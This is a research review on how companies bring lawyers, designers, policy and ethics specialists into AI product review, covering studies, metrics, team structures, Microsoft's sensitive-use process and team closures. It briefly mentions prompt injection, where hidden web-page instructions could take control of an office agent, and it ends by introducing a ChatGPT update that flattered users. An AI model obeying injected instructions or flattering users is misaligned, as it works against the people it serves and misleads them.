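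In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a web tool for finding harms while a product is still a plan. They put 18 people who work on AI products in the United States into six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for three products based on real incidents. The product manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each.

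Every reviewer used three tools, one per plan, and the researchers varied the order between teams. The simplest was a Google document with a table from Microsoft's Harm Modeling framework. A basic version of AI LEGO divided the plan into stages, such as collecting data and training the model, and included questions about each stage. The full version also used a language model, GPT-4, to play people the product might affect.

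Reviewers found an average of 1.9 harms with the document, 3.7 with the basic version of AI LEGO and 5.6 with the full version. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool the reviewers had used. They judged the harms found with AI LEGO more likely to occur, but no more severe.

Product managers and designers usually belong to the product team, and the study included no lawyers, policy staff or civil rights staff. Ordinary members of a product team found nearly three times as many harms with a better tool, so the results support the second view at least as well as the first. GPT-4 is also far behind today's models, which could probably play the affected people more convincingly.

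The results warrant caution because only 12 people reviewed plans, they didn't know their teammates, and they never discussed the plans with one another. The people who built the tool also ran the study and scored the harms. Wu and colleagues warn that simulated people are unlikely to reveal blind spots that come from lived experience or a particular culture. Two of the designers also worried about this, and one said she couldn't judge whether the harms were real or how to prioritize them without doing her own research.

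The larger experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), tested whether engineers write less biased software when they have better data or advice. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from details in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and 60 were freelancers.

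The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

- Some got training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not representative of everyone the program would judge. A company that has performance records only for people it chose to hire faces the same problem.
- Some got data without the flaw.
- Some got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
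- Some got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder when the data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias.

The results for the written advice matter most for the debate about checklists. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and engineers who got the paper wrote worse programs on the whole than those who got only the reminder. A specialist who sends a product team written advice may therefore achieve less than she expects. Having someone available to explain the method might have helped, but Cowgill and colleagues didn't test that.

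They also found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment could have missed an effect for those groups. The result still gives companies reason to doubt that a female engineer will find bias against women just because she is a woman.

Mixed groups did have an advantage. Two men's prediction errors tended to go in the same direction, while a man's and a woman's did not. If two predictions have the same error variance and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging leaves 80% of the variance when the correlation is 0.6 and 50% when it is zero. A mixed pair can therefore do better than a matched pair even if neither member is a better engineer.

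That agrees with older usability research, in which similar reviewers kept finding the same problems and the usual formula overestimated how many they would find. But Cowgill and colleagues studied variety in gender, not profession, and they averaged numerical predictions. A company can't average a lawyer's objection with an engineer's test result.

### Why successes don't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of harms that specialists find. Companies publish a few of the harms their specialists found, but nobody knows how many there were to find, so four published successes could be four out of five or four out of 400.

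The published cases are also unrepresentative. Companies have good reason to describe a harm they handled well, especially if the public already knows about it, as with Twitter's cropping, but less reason to describe one their specialists missed. They may also keep quiet about a harm a lawyer caught before launch, because an account of it could help someone sue. The public record could therefore make specialists look better or worse than they are.

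Companies also seldom publish false alarms, although Twitter did report that it had looked for a bias towards women's bodies and found none. A reviewer who objects to everything will find every harm but will also delay many harmless products. Without a count of mistaken warnings, a high detection rate could just mean that the reviewer objects a lot.

A company with good records could estimate how many harms both specialists and product teams missed. One method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two independent searches. Say specialists find 20 harms in a product, the product team separately finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The specialists found six of the team's 15, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all harms, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two groups together found 29, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

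The estimate's accuracy depends on the two searches being independent and all harms being equally easy to find. If both groups notice the obvious harms and overlook the subtle ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. If the engineers find mostly technical harms and the specialists mostly legal ones, the lists will overlap less and the total will be too high. The company would also have to keep the two groups from talking to each other until both had finished, which would make the product review worse.

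Researchers can avoid this problem by using products whose harms they already know, as the older inspection experiments did with planted errors. AI LEGO's scenarios came from real incidents, so researchers in a similar study could give those scenarios to teams with and without a civil rights lawyer and count how many in each group predict the harm that actually happened. The study would cover only harms that somebody noticed.

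## How specialists and engineers learn to work together

Specialists have to describe the harms they find in a way that engineers can act on, and engineers have to explain the system well enough for specialists to know where to look. AI LEGO couldn't test this exchange because its reviewers worked separately. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who do this work.

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who build AI products, then ran five workshops with six of them and six new participants. The 23 participants came from 17 companies. They included six data scientists, three product managers and six user experience (UX) practitioners, who design products or research how people use them. Only two were subject experts, and the researchers had no category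 for lawyers or policy staff, so the results are a better guide to working with user researchers than with lawyers. All the participants had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the study doesn't cover teams that never tried to.

### Judging the model or the experience

Participants said that engineers and data scientists judged a product mainly by the model's outputs. They said designers and product managers knew more about what customers experienced but often couldn't turn that knowledge into a test.

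An engineer testing the ranking assistant might report that its rankings agree with recruiters' 94% of the time. A user researcher might report that applicants with foreign degrees give up because the online form doesn't list their universities. Both could be right, because the engineer's test starts with completed applications and so would never include the people who gave up. A better ranking model wouldn't help those applicants.

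Engineers can also see a fault where users see none. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. One, who worked on voice controls for cars, described sessions in which people thought aloud as they used the system. When it did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done what they wanted.

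### Bridging work

Some participants in the 2023 study took it on themselves to translate concepts, methods and goals between roles, which the researchers call bridging work. One product manager turned some of the team's regular meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team went through how the model could fail and what its false positives and false negatives would mean in use. For each step in building the model, the product staff set a fairness requirement and the engineers wrote down how to meet it.

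In the ranking assistant, a false negative is a good applicant ranked so low that nobody sees her. A false positive is a weak applicant a recruiter spends ten minutes on. An overall error rate counts the two equally, but a team that discussed them would probably weight them differently.

A UX practitioner ran similar sessions and sketched diagrams while colleagues talked, to show how their different measures connected. The colleagues began to use similar terms "because they finally understood each other's goals".

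Agreeing on a term doesn't always resolve a disagreement. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study held a meeting to clarify what everyone meant by evaluation, and found that designers and product managers meant user experience while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on "groundedness", which the participant admitted was the measure "they were rejecting the least". It measures whether the customer's own documents support an answer, but an answer can meet that standard and still be useless or insulting.

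Other participants in the 2023 study ran design workshops, like those designers hold with clients, to ask what a fair product recommendation would be. Newcomers to the subject often didn't know what to say, so one practitioner brought a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics. Several organised company-wide hackathons, where teams quickly build something together, because engineers already knew the format. These often took place while a team was still defining its problem, when changing course is easy.

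Glossaries helped explain the mathematics. A data scientist in healthcare worked with UX researchers to explain fairness measures through real situations. Two of these measures were demographic parity and equalized odds. Demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds applies that requirement separately to the people who should be selected and to those who shouldn't.

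A glossary entry with a worked example could help a nurse who has never heard of equalized odds or demographic parity see why the choice between them matters and say which one suits a product. In an invented entry, a model picks patients for a scan. Of 1,000 older patients, 100 are ill, compared with 20 of 1,000 younger ones. In both groups the model picks 90% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, so it satisfies equalized odds. It picks 135 older patients (90 ill and 45 healthy) and 67 younger ones (18 ill and 49 healthy), so it fails demographic parity. To reach parity by scanning more younger patients, the hospital would have to scan another 68, of whom at most two would be ill.

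Participants also annotated their companies' fairness guidelines, which they found too abstract. A product manager added examples and questions about what each guideline meant for software that detects the sentiment of a text. A UX practitioner wrote a shared document listing a system's direct users and other people it might affect.

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they had tailored, or would tailor, a general fairness checklist to their own work. Some items were hard to turn into tasks, such as considering whom a system will give power to or take power from. A policy and risk adviser loved that item but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the ranking assistant, somebody would have to think of an answer, such as letting applicants see and correct the facts the software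 has taken from their résumés.

Discussing the checklist could help a team even if the checklist itself didn't. A data science manager said that an early conversation about race and gender let the team later remind people that the model included this data to measure whether it affected groups differently. Without that reminder, an engineer may delete the data. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring sex. In the ranking assistant, doing so would leave employment gaps in the data, which can disadvantage women, and make that disadvantage harder to measure.

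Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, and the researchers who ran the study had helped create the checklist. Neither this study nor the 2023 study measured whether teams found more harms after a workshop or a meeting, so the evidence for bridging work consists of accounts from people who chose to do it.

### Turning an interview into a test

A participant in a study by van der Maden and colleagues tested a chatbot with a varied group of people, and a young Black woman said it seemed "really patronizing". The team hadn't noticed this. Her comment was valid, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or the order of the conversation.

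Suppose the ranking assistant gets a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. A user researcher interviews 12 applicants, and four women over 50 call the chatbot patronising. An engineer suggests sending it identical questions under different names and ages, then comparing the replies. The replies don't differ, so the engineer concludes that there is no problem. But the women disliked replies that the chatbot gives everyone, perhaps because recruiters had talked down to them for years. They hadn't complained that it treated other people better.

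The researcher needs a test of the replies themselves:

1. She returns to the interviews and marks each moment when an applicant objected. Two patterns stand out. The chatbot explains things that applicants have already shown they know, and it praises them for trivial acts such as uploading a file.
2. She and the engineers agree that a reply counts as patronising if it does either.
3. Two people who didn't write the definition read 100 replies and mark 30 as patronising.
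4. The team sets a limit of five in 100, changes the chatbot's instructions and repeats the test.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) separates the broad idea, the precise definition, the test and the resulting measurements in much the same way. It argues that machine learning teams tend to go straight from the idea to the test. For example, two widely used tests for stereotyping relied on online workers who had no precise definition and so used their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. *Position* (2025), a fuller version of the argument, adds that keeping the definition separate from the test lets people without technical skills debate what the word should mean. An applicant who doesn't know how to build a test could still tell the team that its definition of "patronising" leaves something out.

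The test result in this example leaves out a good deal. Suppose applicants read the same 100 replies and find 40 patronising, including 24 of the 30 that the test flagged. If the engineers fix all 30, the test flags none, but 16 replies that applicants find patronising remain. Some of these may be harmless alone but irritating in context, such as a third reminder to check one's spelling. The result also gives a mildly annoying reply the same weight as one that makes somebody abandon her application, and it doesn't record the experience with recruiters that explained the women's reaction.

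The test is still worth having, because engineers can run it after every change and the researcher can't interview 12 people every time. But she should interview a few more applicants after the fix, because otherwise the team would have no way of knowing about the other 16 replies.

### Why teams prefer numbers

Specialists put up with these losses because numbers get engineers' attention. One product manager in the 2023 study started scoring models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to any that came without an analysis of fairness or explainability. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Another found that calculating differences between groups made it much easier to explain to data scientists why fairness work mattered.

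Many participants knew that scores and percentages have drawbacks. A third product manager called showing a number a "trick to communicate" and doubted that it was the best way to represent fairness. The product manager who calculated group differences acknowledged that the figures were often inaccurate measures of the actual harm. If the 1-to-10 score mainly reflects whether a team did an analysis, a team could also score well when a thorough analysis shows that its model is unfair.

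Condensing several results into one number hides even more. A data scientist in van der Maden and colleagues' study chose a measure called the F1 score because colleagues could grasp a single figure, even if they didn't know exactly what it meant. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, with recall, the share of real problems that the test flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

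The test for patronising replies has a precision of 24/30, or 80%, and a recall of 24/40, or 60%, which gives an F1 of about 0.69. A test with 60% precision and 80% recall would have the same F1, but it would miss only eight of the 40 patronising replies instead of 16. A user researcher would care about that difference but couldn't see it from the F1 alone.

A team that has chosen a metric may still not know how to act on the score. The participant whose team had settled on groundedness asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5. The best answer was that the team would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead it to withdraw the product. Of the 19 people interviewed, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. The difficulty is partly technical, because a bad answer may come from the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or a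 combination of these. A specialist can help by agreeing with the engineers beforehand on what they will change in response to each result.

### Piggybacking on privacy review

Piggybacking means adding questions about harm to a process that is already required. One data scientist in the 2023 study had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias in their AI features, but the company rejected it several times. A colleague suggested adding the fairness questions to the privacy team's ten-question assessment, which every product team already had to complete before a launch.

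Teams now had to answer the questions. "We don't have to persuade people to fill out this form," the data scientist explained. People from other teams also got in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness. The account doesn't mention any product that changed as a result, and teams can still answer compulsory questions carelessly.

A product manager used the same approach, adding "little things" to privacy practice because nobody needed convincing that privacy mattered. The policy and risk adviser in Madaio and colleagues' study also preferred to fit new topics into existing reviews to avoid "review fatigue".

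The data scientist and the product manager both saw the arrangement as temporary and wanted a separate fairness assessment once they had more support. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last without more resources from senior leaders, and also wanted the company to examine where privacy and fairness conflict. For instance, a privacy reviewer may tell a team to delete data on applicants' race that a fairness specialist needs to check whether the assistant ranks Black applicants lower. If both sets of questions are on one form that belongs to the privacy team, the privacy reviewer will probably win.

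Staff can add questions to privacy procedures only if their company has such procedures. Everyone who described doing this worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. A start-up with 15 people may have no privacy assessment.

### Work that nobody counts

Colleagues of a machine learning engineer at a small consultancy kept asking her the same questions about fairness, so she wrote a free crash course in her spare time. The company later used it to train new employees. She sometimes had to make several major revisions in a week to keep it current, and she and two participants from other companies agreed that managers usually overlooked such work.

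Colleagues also underestimated how long fairness work would take. When a UX practitioner scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they didn't already have the answer from the last one. A research scientist described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving others to write up the principles. Most of the companies didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations, so someone who spent a week preparing a workshop could look less productive than someone who spent it writing code.

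Responsibility for fairness can fall hardest on the people with the least power to make others share it. The engineer who wrote the course was frustrated that colleagues dodged responsibility, but as a woman of colour she felt uncomfortable lecturing them about why fairness should come first.

Staff shortages make this worse. The review of 161 studies found repeated reports that companies had too few people in design, user-facing and policy roles, and that the people in those roles often lacked job security. Practitioners made up for the shortage by taking on work beyond their formal roles, which the review links to burnout. A company that relies on one such employee to help its lawyers and engineers understand each other loses that help when she resigns.

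Researchers suggested in 2023 that companies include this work in performance targets, though they acknowledged that it is difficult to measure. Counting workshops would encourage staff to hold more of them, even if nobody learned anything. A company could instead ask engineers which colleagues had helped them find or fix a problem, and give those colleagues time for this work in their schedules.

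### Lawyers, policy staff and outside experts

Researchers know more about how user researchers work with engineers than about how lawyers do. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, UX professionals and programme managers often acted as coordinators, for example by turning users' reactions to a language model into feedback that engineers could use. People with backgrounds in law, ethics and design often struggled to turn policies into instructions for technical teams. Engineers, in turn, had seldom learned to explain the results of a fairness test to compliance staff.

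*Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) argues that lawyers help to shape AI systems without recognition, and that designing systems with them is difficult. Some teams use lawyers as testers. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study who worked on legal research software said that a thumbs-down from a user was of little use, because a legal answer can go wrong in very specific ways. A lawyer can tell whether the software cited the wrong case or misread the right one. Testing software is a different job from advising the company on its own legal risks, and a lawyer who is good at one may not be good at the other.

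Engineers can also work with experts to write rules for a model. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) describes an AI lab that held online workshops with nine outside experts twice a week for 15 weeks. At 60 to 90 minutes each, the workshops could take up to 45 hours of an expert's time. *PolicyPad* (2025), which grew out of observing nine mental health experts, presents software that lets a small group draft a rule, see how the model behaves under it and revise it immediately. Because a policy expert sees at once if the model takes the rule too literally, an engineer is less likely to misinterpret what the expert intended.

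In eight sessions, 22 experts in mental health and law wrote more novel rules with PolicyPad than with a simpler alternative. Their rules covered topics such as emergencies and when the model should ask for missing information before giving advice. Novel rules aren't necessarily better, so a company would still have to test whether they made the model safer.

Experts can also be wrong about how people will react to a machine. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in testing generative AI for harmful behaviour. One worked on a therapy chatbot for which psychologists had recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, so the team had to use shorter ones. Interviews with users could have revealed this early, but few of the testers drew on user research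 to decide which harms to look for. Asked whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of a shopping platform.

Close collaboration may also narrow what specialists look for. One tester told Ren and colleagues that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests, and become less creative. This is one person's impression, but it fits the older experiments in which people with similar training missed the same problems. After two years of joint meetings, a specialist may have started to overlook what the engineers overlook, so a company should also have someone who did not attend the meetings test the product.

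## When specialists are brought in and what power they have

Specialists' influence on a product depends a lot on when the company brings them in, who has to act on their findings, and who decides their pay. Even a lawyer and an engineer who understand each other perfectly will achieve little if they first meet a week before launch, or if the product manager can ignore the lawyer's advice.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied these conditions by interviewing 25 people. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning and had no ethics role. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews therefore leave out people whose employers most restricted what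 they could say.

### Arriving too late

Interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training a model and setting a launch date. One interviewee wondered why teams came "so late in the game", and thought that consulting specialists earlier would prevent most of the anger this caused.

An objection takes more work to act on the later it is raised. Suppose a civil rights specialist objects to the ranking assistant using gaps in employment. During planning, the engineers can leave the gaps out in a day. After training, they have to remove the gaps, retrain the model and repeat their tests, which might take three weeks. If the schedule has only one spare week, the team would resist an objection after training that it would have accepted during planning, even though the harm is the same.

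Some advice is of little use unless it comes early. Several interviewees mentioned an ethical problem that the company could best have solved by not using AI for the feature, but a team that has already spent six months building the feature is unlikely to accept that advice.

A specialist needs to see the plan while it is easy to change, and the working product before it reaches the public. Nobody could have noticed that the chatbot for applicants was patronising until it had written some replies.

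### Advice without authority

Ali and colleagues found that product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff usually couldn't require a change. One interviewee recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back an ethics team that got in the way of somebody's product.

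Some managers saw no need for advice. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and such problems rarely arose. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Other managers may not know there is a team to consult. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is.

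Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One identified the most influential person in each product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". This pitch works less well when the people harmed are not the customers, as with applicants whom the ranking assistant wrongly rejects.

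Specialists found it harder to persuade product teams because companies judged those teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users. Anyone who wanted to slow a product down had to show that doing so would benefit the business. One doctoral student spent an internship looking for evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harm alone than by limiting the feature that caused it, but he didn't see any while he was there. A company can measure lost clicks within days, while a lawsuit or a loss of trust may take years to emerge.

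Persuasion also depends on relationships, which reorganisations break up. The same student had three bosses in three months. A user researcher who has spent a year winning an engineering manager's trust has to start again when the company moves that manager to another product.

Outsiders have similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignored, or whether those recommendations were any good.

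### Who takes the risk of objecting

If a company has no procedure for stopping a launch, an employee has to take the initiative to try. One interviewee started the AI ethics work at a company but later left because he expected that he would discover a serious problem near launch and "basically need to be the whistle-blower". He saw no protections for anyone in that position, and he thought ethics staff were often too junior to tell a team to cancel its product.

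Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. A woman of colour said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, and that she felt obliged to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening. She also had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. A company that relies on individuals' courage to speak up will tend to hear objections from the people who risk the most by objecting.

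A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal alternative, where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development and sensitive products then needed a committee's approval. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement. It makes raising objections part of somebody's job, although it doesn't guarantee that the committee will listen.

### What has changed since 2019

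The problem predates these interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Their sample is unusually broad, with three people in legal roles, four in policy and six in product management, but the researchers recruited participants through personal recommendations and 21 were in the United States.

Eleven of the 26 interviewees did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Interviewees most commonly said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some used this in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative newsroom. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and only their results persuaded the company to create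 a full-time team.

Rakova and colleagues then ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at different levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto a system, with no one able to overrule the veto. That would give specialists real power, but it would let one mistaken reviewer end a useful product. A company could reduce that danger by allowing an appeal to executives outside the product team, who would have to explain their decision in writing.

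More companies now have formal arrangements. Deng and colleagues, in their review of 161 studies, describe recent research that found mandatory checklists, internal audits and cross-department oversight boards. Some leading companies require products to meet set risk thresholds before release.

Resources have improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. A company can make review compulsory and still give reviewers too little time to do it. Product teams often set the timetable and the budget, and practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that short deadlines limited them to superficial tests for bias. Start-ups offered even less support than large companies. The count shows that the complaint is widespread, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is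 at any one company, and researchers who interview people about obstacles will naturally hear about them.

### Three places to put specialists

A company can put its specialists in a central team, place them inside product teams, or run a central office with a network of local contacts. The table compares the three based on interviews and reasoning, not on how launches turned out under each.

| Arrangement | Independence | Knowledge of the product | Speed |
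|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Product managers don't set its members' pay, but executives can close it | Limited to what product teams show it | Slow when many launches arrive together |
| Specialists inside product teams | Weak if they share the team's manager and targets | Good, because they see plans and changes as they happen | Fast |
| Central office with local contacts | Stronger in the office than among the contacts | Good if the contacts have time and know what to refer | Fast for routine questions, slower for cases that go to the office |

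A specialist inside the ranking assistant's team who heard that the engineers planned to use employment gaps could object the next day. But if the product manager decides her bonus, she will find it harder to object again. She may also have to justify her work by the team's own measures. People inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left.

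Spreading specialists across product teams also limits the kinds of knowledge each team has. A company with ten specialists could build a central team of three lawyers, three user researchers, two policy experts and two human rights experts, and every product could draw on all four kinds of knowledge. If it instead assigns one to each of ten product teams, seven teams will have no lawyer and eight will have no human rights expert.

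Companies can mix these features. For example, a specialist can sit with the engineers while a central office decides her pay and promotion. She would still want to get along with the engineers, but they couldn't punish her for delaying their launch.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI oversees the riskiest products, while "champions" inside the product groups help engineers follow the company's rules from day to day. A council of corporate vice-presidents, co-led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, meets every quarter to oversee the programme.

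According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a product counts as a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life in an important way
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

The ranking assistant would qualify under the first criterion because it affects who gets a job. Misuse counts too, so a product team can't avoid review by describing only the intended use.

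The office handled more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the about 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved products built for a particular customer.

That is about nine cases a week, enough for delays to become a problem in an office with little spare capacity. In a simple model, where cases arrive at random, vary in length and go through one at a time, the average time from submission to decision is:

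1 ÷ (cases the office can handle per week − cases that arrive per week)

A review office that can handle 10 cases a week and receives nine takes an average of one week to finish each case. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a week, the average doubles to two weeks. Raising capacity from 10 to 11 cases a week would then cut the average to about three working days. A company that complains about slow reviews may therefore need only one or two more reviewers.

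Microsoft describes two of the reviews in some detail. One covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. The main risks reviewers identified were largely technical, such as hidden instructions in a web page that could take control of the agent. But the finished product also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. These limits are closer to what a civil rights lawyer would ask for.

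The other covered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that users would leave out important facts. For example, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. A test that scored answers only against the question as written could have missed this problem. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. The team also interviewed people from different social and economic backgrounds before release.

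The number of cases doesn't show how much power reviewers have, because it counts what teams submitted, not what reviewers changed or stopped. Microsoft states in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing that teams must notify the office of a sensitive use and take "additional governance steps". A duty to notify is weaker than a duty to get permission. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. If so, the review can end in a refusal, but companies could give outsiders a much better idea of how often this happens by publishing the number of refusals, delays and required changes each year.

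### When companies close the team

Meta, then called Facebook, set up a central team called Responsible Innovation in 2018. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, and consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about new products. It advised Facebook Dating against letting people filter possible partners by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*.

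The advice illustrates what a product team's own measures can miss. A race filter might do well in an A/B test, because users who wanted one would use it and perhaps find matches faster. The people they filtered out would receive fewer messages without knowing why. It isn't clear from the public account whether the product team had wanted the filter, so the advice is weak evidence of the specialists' power.

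Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, during wider cost-cutting and two months after the company reported its first fall in revenue since going public (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and would move most members to other jobs, but it did not guarantee a job for everyone. Zvika Krieger, who later criticised Meta's automated risk review, had been the team's director.

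Twitter went further that November, when Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, dismissed about half its staff, including nearly all of the machine learning ethics team that had worked on Twitter's image cropping. Rumman Chowdhury, who led that team, was also one of the researchers on the 2019 interviews about what such teams need to survive.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, while laying off 10,000 people. The team had helped product teams turn the company's principles into designs. Schiffer and Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that it had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI. Review continued, but the company lost people who worked closely with designers just as it was hurrying to put OpenAI's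 models into its products.

Meta's civil rights team lost its founding leader, Roy Austin, in January 2025. Axios (2025) reported that he was leaving in the same week that the company ended its diversity programmes, shut down a fact-checking operation and loosened its rules on hate speech. Austin wrote that members of his team would "continue their work" in different parts of the company (The Verge Today, *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*). If that means Meta split the team up, its members may now be closer to the products but less able to oppose the people who run them.

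Meta also lost a source of outside advice when the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, left the company's civil rights advisory group in protest at the January changes, according to Digital Watch's *Meta under fire for scrapping diversity and moderation policies*.

According to The Week, most of the people Meta cut from its risk team in October 2025 had reviewed projects for risks such as privacy breaches and false content.

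Meta has also cut the staff who moderate posts. Employees said, in an account relayed by Harrison Dupré, that by November 2026 some of these teams had shrunk to between half and two-thirds of their former size. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then learned that they no longer existed. A product manager looking for advice before a launch could also find that the relevant team is gone.

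Closures show that a central team may not depend on any product manager but still depends on executives, who can close it when revenue falls or the owner changes. They don't prove that central teams are less secure than other arrangements, because journalists notice when a company abolishes a named team but seldom when it dismisses one user researcher from each of 20 product teams.

### Official texts that call for mixed teams

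Outside rules can make it harder for a company to cut specialists. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often won support by pointing to existing or expected regulation, particularly in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Two American documents call for something similar to a review by people from several fields, but neither requires private companies to hire anyone.

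The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, recommends that decisions about AI risk be "informed by a diverse team" with a range of disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers". Following both recommendations would give the ranking assistant a diverse team and a reviewer who had not built it.

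NIST's framework is voluntary, but Deng and colleagues report that recent studies found practitioners building it into their companies' procedures. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The sentence about a diverse team comes under a heading on workforce diversity, although much of what it asks for is a mix of professions.

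In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. It requires large agencies to set up AI governance boards of officials from different parts of the agency. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and the assessment must include an "independent review" by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies should also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

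The memorandum has more force than NIST's text, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, so much of the enforcement is internal. A federal agency that relied on the ranking assistant to choose which applicants to interview would probably need the independent review, but the memorandum doesn't require one from a supermarket chain that bought the same product.

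## When specialists warn and the company launches anyway

The public record of three recent cases is detailed enough to trace warnings from staff and advisers through to the company's decision. The cases are an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT that flattered users, Meta's rules on how its chatbots may talk to children, and OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults.

A harm can get past review in four ways:

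- Harm not seen: nobody in the company notices it before launch.
- Harm seen but not provable: somebody notices it but has no evidence that colleagues will accept.
- Harm proved but outweighed: the people who decide accept the evidence and launch anyway, because they care more about something else.
- Harm approved by the reviewers themselves: the people whose job is to object sign off.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

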